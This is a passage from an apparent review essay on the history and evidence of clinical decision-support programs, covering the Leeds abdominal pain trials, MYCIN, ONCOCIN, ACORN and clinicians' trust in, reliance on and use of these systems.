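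Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) were more cautious in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a British review of diagnostic tools. They wrote that doctors "probably" feel more comfortable with a simple, transparent method than with a black box, whose workings they can't see. They contrasted the Alvarado score, which adds up points for eight symptoms, signs and test results, with a neural network. To support the claim about comfort, they cited two papers from the early 1990s that Wyatt had co-written, one on the problems of evaluating neural networks as medical aids and the other on philosophies for designing decision support. Neither title mentions a survey of doctors, so the "probably" was sensible.

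The same review proposed having doctors choose between whole tools, as a better way to learn what they wanted than asking them to rate features one at a time. In one sample question, both tools take 15 minutes to use, but a Bayesian tool detects 95% of appendicitis cases and a neural network detects 98%. A doctor who picks the Bayesian tool accepts three more missed cases per hundred patients with appendicitis. That choice gives some idea of how much accuracy the doctor would give up for a familiar method, which a rating of 1.42 does not. Liu and colleagues searched the medical literature up to June 2003 and found no study of this kind on decision support.

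Researchers have since put similar choices to patients and the public, and the answers depend heavily on the method. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes a survey about skin diagnosis in which patients' choices gave explainability slightly more weight than accuracy, 26.6% against 20.6%. It contrasts this with British citizens' juries, whose members had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one. Between 86% and 92% chose accuracy for health care. The participants were not doctors, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with any survey that lets people ask for both accuracy and explainability.

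### What clinicians say now

Clinicians still say they want explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, found that 79% of those surveyed agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its output increases trust. Only 47% agreed that such systems give reliable and accurate insights. Two interview studies from 2025 reached quite different conclusions about how much explanation matters.

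Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that reads a patient's questionnaire answers and estimates which of four treatments fits best. It displays the evidence for and against each treatment, much as GLADYS did for dyspepsia, and a plot of its uncertainty. The psychologists liked both displays and said both helped them trust the model.

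In one of the four invented cases, the explanation helped the psychologists see why the model was right. The patient was afraid of heights and bridges, but his total scores were low on all the questionnaires they usually relied on. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia and pointed to a single answer, missed by several of the psychologists, in which he had reported a phobia. This explanation was unusually useful because they could check the answer in the record within seconds.

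But their trust also grew because the model agreed with them, which is a weaker reason. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then wondered whether psychologist and model might both be wrong. The researchers had not shown the group any figures on the model's accuracy, so agreement was the group's main evidence. Even so, they would let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not turn patients away or make a diagnosis. They also objected that it could not read what patients had written in their own words.

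British clinicians who read electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) were much less interested in explanation. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 of them for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*. Most distrusted the automatic readings their machines already printed, and several had learned during training to ignore them. When asked about future AI, most did not mind whether they could understand the algorithm, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency doctor said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because the work was already overwhelming.

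The two groups were answering different questions, because the ECG readers were imagining a system with guaranteed accuracy, while the psychologists had a real model but only their own impressions of its accuracy. Clinicians may want explanations most when they have no other evidence of a system's accuracy. If so, they want explanations partly for reassurance, which a well-run accuracy study could provide better.

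Clinicians in the ECG study also saw traces with colours marking the part that the algorithm had used, and they generally preferred these to the current printouts. One doctor explained that the highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This is a risk, because it would presumably add the same weight to a wrong conclusion.

Other recent work has asked clinicians which kind of explanation they prefer. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. One scored how much each measurement contributed to the prediction, another showed what would have to change for the prediction to change, and the third gave an if-then rule. All three raised participants' stated trust, and the contribution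 scores raised it most. However, the researchers had designed all five test patients to look high-risk, and the model rated them all as high-risk, so more trust was reasonable in each case. The study therefore could not show whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a bad prediction.

If-then rules did even worse in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026). The physicians who reviewed the design unanimously asked the developers to leave the rules out, and one wrote "False security" as the reason. The rules only approximated a more complicated model, unlike MYCIN's rules, which were the program's actual reasoning. The physicians worried that inexperienced colleagues would mistake the approximation for the model's own reasoning.

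### When behaviour differs from the answers

Clinicians' opinions can change once they have used a system. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from scans, first alone and then with a model's help. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such a model in practice fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 afterwards. Most physicians in the Stanford survey had presumably never worked with a diagnostic program, so their hopes for one may also have faded with use.

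Clinicians' behaviour can also differ from the opinions they hold at the time. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice and rely on it anyway, a "perception-behavior gap" it attributes to 2021 work by Gaube and colleagues. The paper also describes an experiment in which the form of an explanation changed how readily radiologists took advice, largely without their noticing. If so, asking them which form they rely on would not have revealed the effect. Explanations that doctors ask for can also have no effect on what they do. In a triage experiment, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), physicians gave the computer's advice the same weight with or without an explanation.

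In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, one participant expected to open the program's explanation only when its estimate of a patient's risk clashed with their own. This would be efficient, since the doctor would see the explanation when one of the two estimates must be wrong, but they would not see it when they and the program had made the same mistake.

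## Hospital trials of the Leeds abdominal pain system

Trials can show what doctors do with a diagnostic program, whereas surveys record only what they expect of it. From 1971 to the early 1990s, researchers tested F. T. de Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain in a long series of hospital trials, first in Leeds and then elsewhere. In most of them, doctors diagnosed more accurately after they began using the program. Much of the debate since has been about why, because doctors who used the program also filled in a printed form about each patient, and many received regular reports on how often their diagnoses had been right.

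### The first trials in Leeds

The first trial ran for 11 months of 1971 in a surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds and covered 304 patients. The registrar, a surgeon in the middle of his training, took each patient's history and examined them. The researchers entered his findings into the computer and compared its most probable diagnosis with the doctors' diagnoses. The computer was right in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, the registrars in 77.0% and the house surgeons, the most junior, in 72.2%.

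The program's advantage was clearest in appendicitis. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases and wrongly suggested appendicitis in only six patients whose pain had no specific cause. The senior doctors recognised 75 and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 such patients. Eight of the program's 25 failures involved patients whose disease was not on its list, such as one with a bleeding ovarian cyst. In two more, the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter.

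This trial measured the program's accuracy but could not measure whether doctors relied on it, because the researchers withheld its output from the doctors treating the patients to avoid influencing them. The team expected doctors to eventually use the program like a stethoscope. A doctor is free to disregard sounds that don't fit the rest of the case, though they sometimes prompt him to look for more evidence. The team thought doctors would need no knowledge of computing to use the program this way, only an awareness that it could be wrong, but did not explain how a doctor would know when it was wrong.

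A companion study from the same year found that the program did worse with clinicians' estimates than with probabilities from real patients. Liu and colleagues later calculated that the program detected 99% of appendicitis cases with the recorded data and 92% with the estimates, while unaided doctors detected 87%. The program beat unaided doctors even with the estimates, which suggests that much of the doctors' difficulty lay in combining the evidence. The result is less encouraging for transparency. A doctor could in principle read the program's probabilities and object to any that clashed with experience, but the program performed worse when its probabilities were based on clinicians' experience.

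In 1974 de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on 552 patients from a trial that had closed in August 1972. The computer was right in 91.5% of cases and the senior clinicians in 81.2%, much as before, but the clinicians improved markedly as the trial went on. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%. Negative laparotomies, operations that find nothing in need of surgery, also became much rarer. A surgeon who simply operates sooner will see fewer burst appendices but perform more unnecessary operations, so a fall in both points to better diagnosis. After the trial closed, both rates rose towards their old levels.

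De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the clinicians had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with the computer. Both are separate from the program's advice. The program required 36 items of information, including where the pain had started, what made it worse and whether the patient had bowel sounds. A doctor who has to supply all of them will examine the patient more thoroughly.

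Liu and colleagues class two later studies of abdominal pain, published in 1975 and 1977, as switchback studies, in which researchers introduce support and later withdraw it to see whether any improvement disappears. The second appears to include data from the first. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) followed 1,537 patients who came to the Leeds infirmary over 13 months. They excluded 341 for reasons such as pain lasting more than a week. Doctors diagnosed the remaining 1,196 using a structured case sheet, and the computer made its diagnosis afterwards.

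The improvement in the trial that closed in 1972 reversed when the researchers left. This is better evidence that the trial caused the improvement than the improvement alone would be, since the benefits of better surgical training would have lasted. The reversal also suggests that the doctors had not permanently learned much, and they seem to have worked more carefully while somebody was checking.

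### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop computers, and de Dombal's group could test it in ordinary hospitals. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial in eight hospitals, from the north-east of England to the south coast. More than 250 doctors took part, and most of those who saw patients first were junior. The software ran on a Commodore PET or an Apple IIe and compared each new patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. The researchers studied 4,075 patients at baseline, before the computers arrived, and 12,662 afterwards.

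| | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendix burst before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decision that put the patient's life at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Patient died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been chance (p = 0.34), although the paper's abstract lists it among the improvements. The other changes were too large to be explained by chance. Some of the gain in the accuracy of first diagnoses came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of cases in which the first doctor recorded none fell from 14.0% in the baseline period to 2.0% in the test period. But firm, wrong diagnoses also became significantly less common, so the doctors were not just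 guessing more often.

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to find out which part of the package was responsible. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, all of which used the structured form. One group also had the computer, one received feedback on their own performance, one had both, and one had neither. With forms alone, the accuracy of first diagnoses rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With forms and the computer it reached 64.8%, and with forms, the computer and feedback it averaged at least 68% in every hospital. In a statistical analysis, the forms and the computers contributed about equally.

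More than half of the improvement among doctors who had forms and a computer also appeared among doctors who had only the paper form. Hasman thought the form worked because it led clinicians to collect more of the relevant information. The form did not interpret that information, and doctors could not over-rely on it as they could on a diagnosis.

The same caution applies to the usage figures. The trial's design encouraged doctors to consult the computer for 7,757 patients, and Adams and colleagues report that doctors obtained its analysis for 75.1% of them. (The counts in the paper add up to 74.1%, the figure Liu and colleagues use.) But doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of cases. A research assistant ran it for them in another 29.6%, and most hospitals do not have a research assistant available to do this. Use also fell in at least one of the eight hospitals once the novelty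 had worn off.

After the trial, the researchers polled 100 users, of whom 76 replied. Most had got used to the forms within two or three days and to the computer within about a week. Almost all said the system had affected their practice, and 94.3% wanted it to be more widely available. Four disapproved of it on principle, and 30.3% found it took too much time when they were busy. The poll measured users' satisfaction but not how much they relied on the system.

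Adams and colleagues considered the risk of over-reliance, writing that it would be a serious drawback if doctors were to "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their own ability to make decisions. They thought this had not happened. The few doctors who disliked the system had ignored it, and the others "appear to have used the system responsibly". When the first diagnosis was wrong, the surgical team corrected it in 37.0% of cases during the test period, compared with 26.9% before, which gives their view some indirect support. But the paper does not separate the mistakes doctors took from the computer from those they made on their own, so it does not show that doctors avoided over-reliance.

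The 1986 trial had serious weaknesses as an experiment. Its main comparison was of one period with a later one in the same hospitals, and people often work better when they know they are being studied. Adams and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the staggered design in four of the hospitals corrected for it. They also noted that the system was meant to change doctors, so significance tests should treat the doctor, not the patient, as the unit.

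Liu and colleagues excluded the trial from their review of the effects on patients. They described it as "eight separate studies" with different protocols and designs, and considered it inappropriate to report the results as if they belonged together. Pooling can mislead. The two Leeds hospitals supplied 31% of the patients in the baseline period but 44% in the test period, while the share from Whipps Cross, a London hospital, fell from 40% to 28%. If doctors in Leeds were always better at diagnosis, this shift alone would have raised the pooled accuracy. But a constant gap of ten percentage points between Leeds and Whipps Cross would have raised it by only about one point, and the actual rise was almost 20. Accuracy also rose in each hospital with a baseline. The improvement was probably real, but its cause is uncertain.

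### Separating the form, the computer and the feedback

Graham Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review in the *British Journal of Surgery*, criticised the trials for poor design, bias, selective reporting and naive statistics. He accepted that patients had fared better where hospitals introduced the system, but attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some of it to feedback. He recommended that future research concentrate on those rather than on the computer.

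The only randomised trial of the Leeds system is the best test of this argument. J. Wellwood, a surgeon who had worked on the eight-hospital study, published the trial with colleagues in 1992, and Liu, Wellwood and others later reanalysed the results. The researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors to four groups, who saw 5,193 patients in total. Only 6% had appendicitis. The table shows the share of appendicitis cases that the doctors' first diagnosis identified and the share of all patients they admitted to hospital.

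| Support for the doctor | Doctors | Patients | Appendicitis identified | Patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% |
| Form | 8 | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Form and program | 12 | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback meetings | 8 | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% |

Each row adds one thing to the row above, so the differences between neighbouring rows estimate the effects of the form, the program and the meetings in turn. Doctors with the form admitted 4.6 percentage points fewer patients than doctors with no support. Adding the program made no difference to admissions, and adding the meetings reduced them by another 4.3 points. Sending more patients home showed no sign of doing harm, as burst appendices were, if anything, rarer in the three supported groups. The groups did not differ significantly in negative laparotomies.

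The form also accounts for most of the improvement in identifying appendicitis, adding 14 points, while the program added another 5.5. Liu and colleagues were unsure whether even the overall difference between the four groups was real. They reported a p-value of 0.035 in their text, but 0.07 after allowing for differences between doctors, and concluded that the doctors without support were not significantly worse. The difference in admissions remained highly significant after the same correction.

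The correction matters because patients who see the same doctor do not provide independent evidence about the program. A cautious doctor will admit more of them whatever the computer advises. Statisticians often express the loss of information as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the extent to which results for one doctor's patients resemble each other. The trial had about 130 patients per doctor. If ρ were only 0.01 (an invented value), the design effect would be 1 + 129 × 0.01 = 2.29, and the 5,193 patients would provide about as much information as 2,270 patients who had each seen a different doctor. Wellwood's team accounted for this resemblance with another method, nested analysis of variance. In many of the earlier trials, a few doctors also saw many patients, and an analysis that ignores this makes the results look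 more certain than they are.

Doctors in the computer groups ran the program in 50% of eligible cases and had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39%. The randomised trial therefore measured the effect of offering the program, and did not show that its advice was useless to doctors who read it. If all of the program's effect came from the cases where the output arrived in time, the 5.5-point improvement for appendicitis would correspond to about 14 points in those cases (5.5 divided by 0.39). That would be a large benefit, but there were only 92 patients with appendicitis in one group and 73 in the other, so the 5.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

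Doctors skipped the program when they were overworked or thought the case too easy to need it. The form took them about three minutes and the analysis about five. Skipping easy cases is sensible if doctors can recognise them. In the eight-hospital trial they apparently could, at least roughly, because the program's measured accuracy rose when Adams and colleagues added back the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. But Hasman describes a study of a different system, which advised junior doctors on treating fractures. Before consulting it, the doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. Doctors that confident would seldom see a reason to open the program, so they would not find out which cases they had wrongly judged easy.

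De Dombal himself produced evidence that live advice might not be necessary. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared structured forms, live computer advice and computer-based teaching for inexperienced doctors in a study of 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross and at Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire. Doctors with the form and live advice did better than doctors with the form alone, but those with the form and the teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice. The study compared groups of doctors over specified periods and was not randomised, so small differences between the groups mean little.

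If teaching can match live advice, some of the benefit attributed to the program in earlier trials may have come from doctors learning which findings matter. An improvement in accuracy while a program is available is therefore not evidence that doctors have learned when to follow it. Learning from worked examples is also good for patient safety, because doctors then make the diagnosis themselves and can't be misled by a wrong answer from the program.

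### Accuracy away from Leeds

How much doctors should rely on a program depends on its accuracy at their own hospital, and the Leeds program was less accurate elsewhere. In the eight-hospital trial, its most probable diagnosis was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%, compared with more than 90% in the first Leeds trials. Hasman points out that doctors in different places interpreted the same clinical terms differently, which could make the program's advice dangerous. The Leeds team had left out findings on which clinicians often disagreed and had carefully defined the rest, but doctors at a new hospital still needed training to record them the same way.

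Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program called CAD-A and an amended version on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original was right in 48% to 59% of cases and the amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65% throughout. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

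That conclusion doesn't follow from the accuracy figures alone. An adviser who is less accurate than the doctor can still help if the two make their mistakes on different patients and the doctor can tell when the adviser is right. In the first Leeds trial, a doctor who copied the computer every time would have made fewer mistakes than the senior surgeons. In Scotland, doing so would have reduced a doctor's accuracy from 65% to as low as 48%. The programs in both places used the same kind of arithmetic, which doctors could have followed equally well in either, so they needed a local record of the program's results to know whether copying it would help or hurt.

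Liu and colleagues compared the Leeds program with unaided doctors only on whether the patient had appendicitis. The table shows three of the studies. The second, by Kirkeby in 1987, had only 77 patients.

| Study | Appendicitis detected, program | Appendicitis detected, doctors | Appendicitis correctly ruled out, program | Appendicitis correctly ruled out, doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Leeds trial, 1972 | 98.8% | 87.4% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
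| Kirkeby, 1987 | 72.2% | 77.8% | 52.5% | 39.0% |
| Wellwood, 1992 | 63.1% | 79.2% | 94.7% | 92.0% |

The review summarises each program's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that it suggests appendicitis in a patient who has the disease divided by the same odds in a patient who does not. In the first Leeds trial the program identified 84 patients with appendicitis and missed one, and it raised nine false alarms among 217 other patients:

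(84 / 1) ÷ (9 / 208) = 1,941

The same calculation for Wellwood's trial gives about 31, which is far lower. The first figure is imprecise, though, because a second missed case would have roughly halved it.

Across 30 studies of diagnostic aids for abdominal pain, Liu and colleagues found that this ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool in the hospital where they had developed it than when they tested it elsewhere. It was three times higher when developers evaluated their own tool, and it fell by about 12% with each later year of publication. These effects overlap, because developers often ran the early studies in their own hospitals and the review examined each factor separately, but they still suggest that the 1972 result was a poor guide to what a doctor at another hospital could expect. In the four comparisons that the review considered least biased, the tools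 were on average no better or worse than unaided doctors at detecting appendicitis or ruling it out.

### The table nobody published

Adams and colleagues do not report doctors' agreement with the program separately for right and wrong advice, so readers cannot calculate appropriate reliance from their paper. They had the program's diagnosis, the first doctor's diagnosis and the final diagnosis, and their figures imply that the program was wrong in 1,828 cases. Reporting the doctors' decisions in those cases would have provided by far the largest body of evidence on whether doctors reject bad advice from a Bayesian program.

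The overall accuracy figures can't show how much doctors relied on the program. Doctors who had the form and the computer were right in 64.8% of cases, and the program was right in 68.2% of the cases that they or an assistant entered. The two figures come from different sets of patients. Doctors could have produced figures this close by usually copying the program, but they could equally have paid it little attention and improved because of the form.

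Liu and colleagues give the program's results for 1,985 patients in the randomised trial, a total that matches the two groups of doctors who had the program. Of these patients, 130 had appendicitis. The program identified 82 of them, while the junior doctors' first diagnoses identified 61. (The 79.2% for unaided doctors in the table above must therefore refer to other doctors, probably more senior ones.) The program therefore identified between 21 and 69 patients whom the junior doctors missed at first, depending on how many patients both identified.

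The false alarms are more relevant to over-reliance. Among the 1,855 patients without appendicitis, the program wrongly suggested it in 98, and the doctors wrongly diagnosed it in about 74. All, some or none of those 74 patients may have been among the program's 98, so the doctors could have agreed with anywhere from 0% to 76% of its false alarms. That range includes the 20% of bad advice that doctor B accepted in the earlier example, and comes close to the 80% that doctor A accepted.

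Even a complete table of agreement would not have shown how often the output influenced a diagnosis. In most cases the doctors had made their diagnosis before the output was available, so it could not have caused any agreement. For the rest, the researchers would have needed each doctor's opinion before and after reading the output. Few studies tested doctors and tools together. Of the 34 studies of abdominal pain tools that Liu and colleagues accepted for their review of accuracy, only two compared doctors who had a tool with doctors who did not, and one was Wellwood's.

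The trials also never tested the effect of transparency. According to Liu and colleagues, the Leeds program gave doctors a list of possible diagnoses with their estimated probabilities. The arithmetic was simple enough for a doctor with patience to check, but a doctor could not tell from a probability of 0.67 for appendicitis which findings had produced it. To test whether seeing the reasoning helped, the researchers would have had to give one group the list alone and another the list with the weight of each finding, but none of the four groups in either the 1986 or the 1992 trial differed in that way.

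## Use and abandonment in everyday practice

During the trials of the Leeds program, researchers encouraged doctors to consult it, and assistants often ran it for them. Few hospitals kept using it afterwards. Sutton wrote in 1989 that computer-aided diagnosis of the acute abdomen had "promised much" but was now little used. In 2006 Liu and colleagues described the Leeds program as "scarcely used today".

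Doctors may not use a diagnostic program because they distrust it, but even those who trust it may not use it because it takes too long, the case looks easy, or nobody senior cares whether they do. A better explanation of the program's advice might persuade doctors who distrust it, but it won't affect the others because they never open the program to read it.

### After the novelty wore off

Clifford, Chan and Hewett worked at one of the eight hospitals in the 1986 trial and published their own results separately. According to Liu and colleagues, staff were keen at first and used the program in 64% of cases, but their interest gradually faded and usage fell to 10%. Doctors may have used it less because they had caught it making mistakes, or because they were tired of typing. Some may also have felt that they had learned what it could teach them, which is plausible given how well de Dombal's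 teaching package later worked.

Better evidence about why districts stopped using the system comes from the North Western Region of England, where seven district health authorities introduced it on trial in 1987. After 12 months only two still used it in routine patient care. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), Clyma and Lancaster interviewed people involved in each district, including the chief executive, the consultant responsible for the system and clerical staff. They identified three main causes: consultants did not support the system, junior doctors had a negative attitude to it, and there was too little clerical help.

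Only the junior doctors' attitude sounds like distrust, and even that is ambiguous, since they may dislike a program because its advice seems poor or because it adds work to a night shift. The other two causes concern the organisation around the program. A junior doctor has little reason to spend five minutes on an analysis that his consultant will never ask to see. The designers also intended the system to include clerical help. De Dombal's estimate of the cost to the health service allowed £3,000 for each computer and another £3,000 a year for a part-time assistant, so a district that bought only the computer had paid for half of the first year's package.

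Airedale General Hospital, by contrast, kept the program for at least twelve years, according to a 1990 account by W. A. F. McAdam, de Dombal and colleagues. McAdam also worked with de Dombal on the teaching study, so the hospital had a committed local partner and close ties to the program's inventor, which most of the North Western districts seem to have lacked. The program could therefore last in an ordinary district hospital, but Airedale is a single case, and it may not have used the program for most of its patients.

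The US Navy met a different kind of reluctance when it tried a diagnostic program for abdominal pain on submarines, where a hospital corpsman usually has to manage without a doctor. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain*, the Navy's report, says corpsmen worried about how the Navy would use the data they sent in, and project staff visited them in person to reassure them. Everyone who used the data sheet found it helpful, and users appreciated the program, but they reported so few cases that the Navy doubted it could ever validate the program. These users distrusted the Navy, so explaining how the program weighed findings such as a tender abdomen would not have reassured them.

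Some hospitals may have been right to stop using the programs, since the ones Sutton tested in Scotland were less accurate than the doctors. A hospital could also drop the computer and keep the paper form. Liu and colleagues estimated, under stated assumptions, that a paper checklist was 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer program.

### Six minutes or two

The most informative comparison is between two versions of the same program. Harvey and colleagues built a Bayesian system for acute abdominal pain and offered it to emergency physicians in 1982. The doctors used a terminal and telephone modem to reach the program on a mainframe. Liu and colleagues report that a consultation took six minutes and that the doctors used the program for 15% of their patients with abdominal pain. In 1991 the team moved it to a personal computer and made it easier to use. A consultation then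 took two minutes, and usage rose to 44%.

The comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from the four minutes saved. The second study took place nine years later, with different doctors and a better interface, when many people had become more familiar with computers. Even so, it shows that use of a program can roughly triple without any new kind of explanation.

Users of the 1991 version were also more likely to call the program reliable. Moving it to a new machine with a friendlier screen would not in itself have made its diagnoses more accurate. If they were no more accurate, these doctors trusted the program more either because it was pleasant to use or because they were more trusting to begin with, and neither would be a good reason to follow its advice.

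Suppose a doctor believes that a program would correct his diagnosis in one patient out of 20. If using it takes six minutes per patient, he spends two hours, on average, for every diagnosis it corrects. If it takes two minutes, he spends 40 minutes. He can trust the program completely and still decide that two hours is too much on a busy night. Using it only for difficult patients, as doctors in the 1992 trial tried to do, could reduce the time spent per corrected diagnosis.

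Faster computers have not removed the problem. *Electronic clinical decision support tool for assessing stomach symptoms in primary care* (2021) describes a study in 42 English general practices, half of which received a tool to help doctors recognise possible cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. The researchers had piloted the tool and gave the practices a support package and continuing help. Recruitment lasted 22 months, and the practices with the tool had 434 eligible patients. Five people used the tool a total of eight times. The doctors described problems getting it to work with their other software. With so little use, the researchers could learn almost nothing about whether doctors trusted the advice.

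### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN could explain its advice better than any of these programs, and the advice was good. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation in which eight judges assessed treatments for ten test cases without knowing who had proposed them. According to *Case Study*, a University of St Andrews lecture on MYCIN, the program scored 65% of the 80 points available. Five members of the Stanford medical faculty scored between 40% and 60%, a research fellow 60%, a senior resident 45% and a student 30%. Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN confidently above the best specialists, but it clearly performed at their level. Because the judges did not know which treatments were MYCIN's, its explanations could not have influenced them.

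MYCIN's builders intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and in 1978 they stopped developing its medical knowledge, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their 1984 book. Another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, gives their reasons. Two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford, money for extending the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to a better design. But the program already worked, and the builders thought they could have tested it on patients with little extra effort. They decided against it because they believed doctors would reject it for "mundane reasons" unconnected with the quality of its decisions.

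Doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most seemed satisfied with their own choices, so the builders doubted that they would seek advice. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. The builders considered linking the machines, but they lacked the resources, and the shared research computer could not have given doctors dependable service anyway. When it was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

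Doctors could not shorten a session by going straight to the important facts, because MYCIN decided which questions to ask and when. Its builders designed it this way largely so that the program would not have to understand a doctor's description of a patient in ordinary language. A colleague, Alain Bonnet, worked on a way for doctors to volunteer information at the start, but it never worked well enough to include. The WHY command did not make the questions less tedious.

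MYCIN's absence from the wards is therefore weak evidence about doctors' trust, because no ward doctor ever had the chance to reject it. Its builders were predicting rejection, just as they had earlier predicted that explanations would bring acceptance, convinced that doctors rejected purely statistical programs mainly because they failed to explain themselves. Yet the Leeds program, which gave doctors only a list of diagnoses and probabilities, reached eight hospitals in one trial alone, while MYCIN, which could explain its reasoning through its WHY and HOW commands, stayed in the laboratory. Explanations were evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a program used.

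Once the team stopped work on MYCIN, its advice began to go out of date. Within five years a new generation of cephalosporin antibiotics, active against many bacteria and less toxic than older drugs, had changed how doctors treated several common infections. MYCIN could still have shown a doctor which rules it had followed, but those rules did not include the new drugs.

### A program that replaced some paperwork

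The Stanford group applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients enrolled in experimental treatment plans. Its designers first studied how information moved through the cancer clinic. Doctors already filled in a flow sheet by hand at each visit, so the team put a version of it on the screen, with a 21-key keypad for entering the numbers. Using the terminal took a doctor five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork. Doctors could fill in the entries in any order or leave most of them blank. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that the clinic had been using the program on a limited scale since May 1981.

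ONCOCIN displayed a short justification for whichever drug dose the doctor had selected with the cursor, so the doctor could read it without entering a separate command. However, the feature that immediately made ONCOCIN more attractive was a small printer, which produced a progress note for the patient's file and saved the doctor from dictating one.

Doctors also complained about the work ONCOCIN created. At first, it interrupted them with extra questions and required a reason whenever they changed its recommended dose, even if they had only rounded it to suit a convenient pill size. The team moved the questions to a later part of the sheet and stopped requiring reasons for small changes.

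The comparison with MYCIN is suggestive because the same group built both programs and both could explain their advice. But ONCOCIN also had an easier task. Written treatment plans already contained most of its rules, the clinic's own cancer specialists had helped design it, and a data manager was on hand whenever it was running. Its builders described it as still an exception to the clinic's daily routine, because it covered only some of the patients.

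### What users claimed and what observers saw

Most of these usage rates depend on good records. Users' own estimates can be misleading, as they were for a program called ACORN ("Admit to the CCU Or Not"). It combined rules with Bayesian calculations to help senior nurses at Westminster Hospital in London decide which patients with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit. *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, a directory from the mid-1990s, reports that audits had found the hospital wrongly sending home 38% of patients with acute heart disease. Patients admitted to the unit waited a median of 115 minutes.

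In a 1987 randomised trial of 150 patients, the share wrongly sent home fell to 20%, but it fell equally in the group treated without ACORN. Staff may have applied what they learned from the program to the other patients, or been more careful because they were in a study. After revising ACORN, its builders found that patients reached the unit 20 minutes sooner, but this time they had no control group.

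ACORN then stayed in routine use until 1990. That year, its 15 users said they consulted it for an average of 77% of eligible patients, but patients' records contained clear evidence of its use for only 23%. The true figure may lie between the two, since a nurse could use the program without recording it. But if the records are even approximately right, the users greatly overestimated how often they used a program they apparently approved of.

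The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did years of fieldwork among the builders of medical expert systems. In her essay "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics", she criticised their habit of attributing a program's failure to the attitudes of people who would not use it. Her criticism bears on the North Western interviews, because a finding that junior doctors had a "negative attitude" does not explain what they thought was wrong with the program.

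Forsythe also studied a program designed to explain migraine to patients. Its builders set out to learn what patients wanted to know, with help from anthropologists, but she argued in "New Bottles, Old Wine" (1996) that the explanations reflected what doctors thought patients ought to know. Her findings may not carry over to doctors, but Stanford's builders ran a similar risk when they wrote explanations for physicians.

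The sociologist Marc Berg used the Leeds program as one of his cases in *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997). He argued that a decision tool works only after people have adapted the hospital's routines and the tool to each other. Staff have to examine patients in a standard way and record the findings using the program's terms, and the builders have to narrow the tool to suit what a particular hospital can supply. If so, a hospital could abandon a program even though its doctors still trusted it. Junior doctors move to new posts every few months, and if nobody trains their replacements to record findings properly, the program gets worse information and the hospital has less reason to keep it.

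### Warnings that print their reasons

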